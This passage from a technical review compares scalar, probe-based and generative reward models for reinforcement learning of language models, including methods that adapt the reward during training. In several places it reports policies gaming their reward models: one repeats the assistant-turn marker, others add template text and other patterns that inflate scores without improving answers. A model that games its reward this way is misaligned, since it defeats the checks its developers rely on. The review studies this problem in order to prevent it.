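The 1.7B probe trained the policy with the highest score and needed much less computation. Judging responses took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the generative judge. The difference in total training time was smaller, 8.9 hours versus 11.2, because much of the judging ran in parallel. But when both judges were 8B, the generative judge scored higher, at 0.594 versus 0.506 for the probe. The generative judge had the lowest static agreement of the five judges but trained the second-best policy.

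These differences are uncertain because each judge trained only one policy and the final test had 100 prompts. The 1.7B probe led the generative judge by 0.049, and their intervals overlap widely. The 1.7B probe led the 8B probe by 0.137, which is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, but another training run could still give a different result.

The choice of evaluator also favoured the probes. GPT-4o produced the labels they were trained on and then scored the final policies, while the generative judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. A probe that had picked up some of GPT-4o's mistakes would have trained the policy to write responses that GPT-4o overrates. Xie and colleagues also had a person compare responses without knowing which policy wrote them. The person preferred the policy trained on the 1.7B probe in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained policy in 6, but this comparison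 did not include the policy trained on the generative judge.

### Nearly constant and tied rewards

To explain why the most accurate probe trained the worst policy, Xie and colleagues looked at the rewards that three of the judges gave at step 800. For each judge, they examined eight groups of four responses.

| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
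|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 8B generative judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

The 8B probe gave almost every response a perfect score. Xie and colleagues suggest that this left GRPO with little to learn from. But if GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, as it usually does, rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 produce exactly the same update as rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Differences in the fourth decimal place would then change the policy as much as large ones. If these small differences are mostly noise, training would push the policy in random directions.

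By contrast, GRPO can't learn from a group in which every response receives the same reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues tested generative judges that marked rubric criteria as true or false. They measured the share of tied pairs in each group of eight responses and the share of groups in which all eight received the same reward. For example, a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, but GRPO can still learn from it because not all the rewards are equal.

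The table shows two cases, both with a Qwen3-1.7B policy, in which changing the judge's instructions greatly increased ties. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, and the policy scores are averages over repeated runs on two benchmarks each.

| Judge and field | Instructions | Tied pairs | Groups with identical rewards | Policy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 and 0.321 |
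| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 and 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion at a time | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 and 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria at once | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 and 0.494 |

In the medical case, more than a third of the groups gave GRPO no training signal because all their responses got the same score, but the policy did just as well. In the science case, the policy did slightly worse. Such ties may not be the cause, because asking this judge about all the criteria at once also made it more likely to accept criteria that the response didn't meet.

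Ties can also be correct, because two responses that meet the same criteria deserve the same reward. Skipping a group of equally good responses wastes computation but doesn't mislead the policy. A scalar model almost never gives exact ties, because its scores can take any value. This helps when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. When they don't, GRPO trains the policy on noise, as may have happened with the 8B probe. Counting ties therefore isn't enough to tell which type of reward model gives better feedback. Researchers would also have to check whether the score differences between untied responses match a gold evaluator's.

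### Hybrid reward models

Some designs combine features of both types. Wu and colleagues' *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses a single model that can either take a score from its first output token or write out its reasoning, and it reasons only when the first-token score is uncertain. This uses less computation than reasoning every time, but it could be risky during training if the policy learns to write bad responses that get confident first-token scores.

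A scalar model can also keep its original output layer next to the new one and continue to learn text generation while it learns preferences, to stop preference training from erasing useful knowledge from the hidden states. Probe judges protect this knowledge in a similar way, by leaving the language model unchanged.

Other systems use a generative model only where they have no better source of reward. In *SHE*, Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Alibaba's shopping sites to decide in five steps how well a product matches a search. A generative reward model scored the first two steps, which interpret the search and the product. Human labels provided the reward for the next two, which check the product's category and attributes. Jiao and colleagues report that using the reward model without these labels can still give competitive results. This compares a generative model with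 human labels, so it doesn't show how a scalar model would have done.

### Evidence on accuracy during training

Wang and colleagues, like Malik and colleagues, reported results only for each policy's best checkpoint, so we can't tell from these results whether scalar or generative models delay overoptimization. They also did not measure how accurately the reward models ranked outputs from later in training.

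Xie and colleagues compared all their policies at step 800, so an earlier decline would at least have lowered the final score. Each judge's rewards at that step can also be compared with GPT-4o's scores. The 8B probe's average reward was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy an average of 0.506 on the test prompts, a gap of 0.49. The gap was 0.27 for the 1.7B probe and 0.11 for the generative judge. By this measure, the generative judge's rewards were the least inflated, even though it had the lowest static agreement. The gaps are approximate because the rewards come from only 32 responses per judge, on training prompts instead of test prompts.

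The 8B probe had clearly stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The policy may have learned to exploit it, or the probe may have scored this policy's responses too high from the start. One response, which GPT-4o scored 0, repeated the marker that opens an assistant's turn, which suggests exploitation. If so, the nearly constant rewards resulted from that exploitation and may not explain why the policy learned so little. Rewards from earlier steps could show which happened.

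Xie and colleagues also tested the 1.7B judges on responses from unfamiliar models by adding Mistral and OLMo responses to the static test. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741, while that of a generative judge built from the same 1.7B model fell from 0.443 to 0.394. The probe's agreement fell more but stayed much higher. Half of the responses in the larger test were the original ones, so agreement on the new responses alone probably fell further for both judges. As in other static tests, none of the responses had been selected for scoring well with either judge.

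A much larger experiment at ByteDance gives clearer evidence of overoptimization with a generative model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Their generative reward model compared each response with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was the known answer. For other tasks, a scalar model chose the best of several responses from the starting policy as the reference. Separate programs checked responses to some tasks directly, for example by running code.

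In Shen and colleagues' first run with an enlarged set of prompts, overall test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then fell. On about 90% of the new prompts, the generative model rated the policy's response above the reference. Shen and colleagues read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the reward without improving the answer. The problem was more frequent and more severe at higher rewards.

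The paper reports that the checking programs resisted this exploitation best, followed by the generative model with known answers and then the generative model without them. This ranking separates the programs' contribution from the generative model's, but it doesn't include a scalar model as the source of reward. It also compares different kinds of task, since creative writing has no known answer to check. The paper is inconsistent about math scores, describing them in one place as rising and then falling and in another as improving throughout.

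The generative model was harder for the policy to exploit when it could compare a response with a known answer. Its output format was the same in both uses, so the difference must come from the known answer or the type of task. A scalar model given the same answer as part of its input might also become harder to exploit.

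## Can the reward be kept accurate while the policy trains?

In most of the experiments so far, the reward stayed fixed while the policy changed. Several newer methods update the reward during training, using the policy's current outputs. If a policy declines under a frozen reward but not under an updated one, the frozen reward probably became less accurate as the policy changed. But the updated reward may also do better because of extra training or help from a stronger model. The clearest test would add a third run, in which the reward gets the same extra training and help, but without using the policy's new outputs.

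### Matching new responses to old ones

Ackermann and colleagues corrected a scalar model by reweighting its old comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also uses the policy's new responses, but without labels. Its method, Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL), starts with a scalar model trained on preference pairs. The policy trains against this model with PPO for one pass through the prompts, then writes one response to each prompt. DIAL adapts the reward model to these responses, and the cycle repeats.

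For this step, the reward model has a second output that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the network's hidden states for old and new responses. This distance is the least average movement that would turn one set of hidden states into the other. Training changes the network to shrink this distance, while the reward output keeps learning from the old labels. If this works, the hidden states for good new responses end up close to those for good old ones, and the responses get similar scores.

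Wu and Choudhury support the idea with a bound:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of responses, and K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. In the earlier straight-line example, K and W are both 5, so the last term is 12.5, although this kind of error can't exceed 1. The bound also uses the distance between the responses themselves, which adapting the reward model doesn't change.

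Matching the hidden states can also preserve the model's mistakes. In the example, the line ranked responses with x from 1 to 4 correctly and those from 6 to 9 in reverse. A network could match the two sets by treating 6, 7, 8 and 9 as 4, 3, 2 and 1, which would correct every ranking, or as 1, 2, 3 and 4, which would leave every ranking wrong. Both mappings reduce the distance between the sets to zero and fit the old labels equally well, so unlabelled responses can't show which is right. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method can find such shortcuts.

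Another problem is that the policy is supposed to improve, but half of the responses in preference pairs are rejected ones. If 90% of the policy's later responses are good, a perfect match would make half of all its later responses resemble rejected ones. At least 40% of all its later responses would then be good but resemble rejected ones.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in reinforcement learning on 227 prompts from XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama-3.1-8B classified the responses, and the true reward was the share of prompts on which the policy correctly complied or refused. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster with DIAL than with a frozen scalar model and was also higher on held-out data.

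This result shows faster learning rather than a prevented decline, and the adapted model also got more training on the old preference pairs. Wu and Choudhury didn't measure reward accuracy in this experiment. They did when they moved reward models from English to other languages, where DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, but the responses in that test didn't come from a policy trained to score well on the reward model.

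### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates a scalar reward model at every training step. R2M passes the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response to the reward model. A small attention module picks out information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own final hidden state. The policy's states have almost no weight at first and gain weight as training proceeds.

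After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. It trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. No person or stronger model checks the labels, so if the reward model overrates a response, the update can teach it to overrate that response more.

The table shows results with GRPO. The dialogue columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column gives win rates on summaries of Reddit posts.

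| Scalar reward | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 17.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M did best in all three settings, and the second row makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gain. Updating the scoring layer on the model's own labels helped a little in dialogue but lowered performance on summaries by 8 points. Self-labelling may have caused the drop, although training on labelled pairs beforehand did just as badly on summaries.

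It is less clear that R2M worked by adapting to the policy as it changed. Huang and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's fixed test set, where it rose from 72.3% for the frozen model to 77.4% after training with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The reward model therefore became better at ranking responses that the policy hadn't written, which is a general improvement rather than a correction for drift. Feeding it hidden states from the starting policy instead would show whether it matters that the states come from the current policy.

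Some of the gain may not come from accuracy. R2M's loss includes an entropy term, which converts the scores in each group to a common scale, turns them into probabilities and favours uneven ones. The entropy is 1.01 for scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it is 0.79, so the term favours making one response stand out, but it contains no information about which response is better.

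Huang and colleagues tested the entropy term without the preference pairs, using the Llama policy and RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The win rate was 28.4% with the frozen reward model, 31.5% with the entropy term alone and 34.5% with the full method. About half of the gain therefore didn't require any preference labels, including the model's own. These results are also for final policies, so they don't show whether the frozen reward model ever caused a decline.

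### Revising a rubric during training

A generative judge offers another option, because developers can change its instructions without changing its weights. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge that scores responses against a rubric. Every five GRPO steps, a separate AI agent running on GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores on each part of the rubric, looks for failures, and proposes several changes.

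The agent can edit the criteria, change how the judge scores them, or change how the scores combine into a reward. The scoring method can matter as much as the criteria. In a test on 20 writing responses with problems such as invented authorities, the average score was 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with a 0-to-1 rating, and 0.42 when points were deducted for flaws.

EvoRS then rescores recent responses, 12 groups by default, with the current reward and each proposed version. It adopts a new version only if that version corrects the failure without distorting the scores of good responses or removing useful score differences within groups. At step 25 of one writing run, for example, the agent found template-like text and weak differences between scores. It tightened three of the rubric's six items to penalize placeholders, unsupported details and visible word counts.

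Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 120 steps on writing and on roleplay. Three strong models graded the final policies. A separate audit counted responses with known reward-hacking patterns, and the agent never saw the audit's categories.

| Generative reward | Writing score | Writing, hacking rate | Roleplay score | Roleplay, hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
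| Same fixed rubric for every prompt | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added from current responses (RLER) | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | – | 60.6 | – |

In roleplay, fixed rubrics left the policy slightly worse than before training, while EvoRS improved it by 4.8 points. In writing, EvoRS beat the best fixed rubric by only about half a point. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, EvoRS again improved roleplay and fixed rubrics made it worse, and this held with a second judge.

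Drawing new criteria from the policy's current responses wasn't enough by itself. RLER, an earlier method, also does this, but it did no better than the fixed rubrics. When Li and colleagues limited EvoRS to editing criteria, its roleplay score fell from 65.7 to 61.2.

The last row of the table is the most informative about staleness. Training the policy on the final EvoRS reward from the start hardly helped, even though that reward already contained the surviving repairs, including whatever GPT-5.4 had contributed. A good set of rules was therefore not enough, and changing the reward during training mattered.

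This has two possible explanations. Rules that suit the late policy may be wrong for the early one, as with the straight line refitted to later responses. Or any fixed rules may fail because the policy has 120 steps to learn to exploit them. Replaying a recorded sequence of EvoRS rewards in a new run would help separate these explanations. If the replayed changes worked as well as fresh ones, reward changes wouldn't need to respond to the current policy's mistakes.

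EvoRS also comes closest to measuring accuracy during training. Li and colleagues audited 480 groups of responses, each group to the same prompt, and compared each reward's ranking with a blind ranking. At most checkpoints, the EvoRS reward agreed with the blind rankings more closely than the other rewards did. In writing, hacking patterns became more common under the other methods, but they stayed less common with EvoRS and fell further after a repair. In roleplay, failures that the rubric had missed became less common after a repair at step 45.

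The agent can still make mistaken repairs, because it relies on its own reading of the policy's outputs and people don't label the test cases. When Li and colleagues removed the option to reject every proposed change, the roleplay score fell to 63.9. The process also slows training. On writing tasks, an average step took 802 seconds, compared with 511 for the simplest fixed rubric.

### Controlling drift with a frozen preference model

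*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen while a controller changes how training uses it. This preference model compares two responses along three learned dimensions. It outputs numbers, so it isn't generative, but unlike an ordinary scalar model, its preferences can form a cycle.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the preference model compares every pair along each dimension. The controller calculates what share of the variation between responses falls on each dimension. It measures drift as

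drift = sum over dimensions of current share × log(current share / starting share)

Suppose three dimensions each start with a third of the variation, and one later has 80% while the others have 10% each. The drift is then 0.46, above the default threshold of 0.2. With a correction strength of 0.5, the controller lowers the dominant dimension's weight from 1 to 0.45 and raises the other two from 1 to 1.27. It also strengthens the KL penalty until the drift falls below the threshold.

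Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the controller, using preference models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. With the 8B preference model, the controller made almost no difference in the first epoch. By epoch 3, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was higher with the controller than without it, by 3.95 points for the 2B preference model and 3.67 for the 8B one. By epoch 5, these gaps had grown to 10.91 and 8.65 points. The runs with the controller stayed within about half a point of their peaks, while those without it declined.

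This result makes it less clear that staleness caused the decline, which nearly disappeared even though the preference model learned nothing new. The policy may have been exploiting one dimension, to which the controller then gave less weight. The stronger KL penalty may also have helped by slowing the policy's changes. Comparing runs with and without the whole controller can't separate these two effects.

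At the end of epoch 3, drift without the controller was only 0.18 with the 2B model and 0.11 with the 8B model. Both values are below the threshold at which the controller acts, yet the win rates already differed by almost 4 points. Either drift had crossed the threshold earlier and come back down, or something else caused part of the difference.

Drift doesn't measure the preference model's accuracy, either. If all of the policy's responses become factually correct, for example, a dimension that tracks factual accuracy will vary little, and the other dimensions' shares will rise even though nothing has gone wrong. A controller with a very low threshold did worse than no controller, which Umer and colleagues attribute to correcting healthy changes like this one.

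### What can be updated in each type

| Part of the reward | Scalar model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the language model | Yes, as in DIAL | Yes, but EvoRS leaves them frozen |
| Output layer | Yes, as in R2M | Yes, though this also changes the text it writes |
| Instructions and rubric | Only if it has learned to use them | Yes, as in EvoRS |
| Calculation of the reward from scores | Yes | Yes, as in EvoRS |

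The main practical advantage of a generative model is that developers can read a change to its rubric, test it on recent responses and undo it. They can also test a change to a scalar model's weights on labelled pairs and undo it, but they can't tell from the weights what the model has learned to reward.

Rubric changes can change what a judge looks for, but unlike weight updates, they can't give it an ability it lacks. An instruction to check the arithmetic, for example, would help only if the judge could do the sum. Otherwise, the judge might need new training, with labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes.
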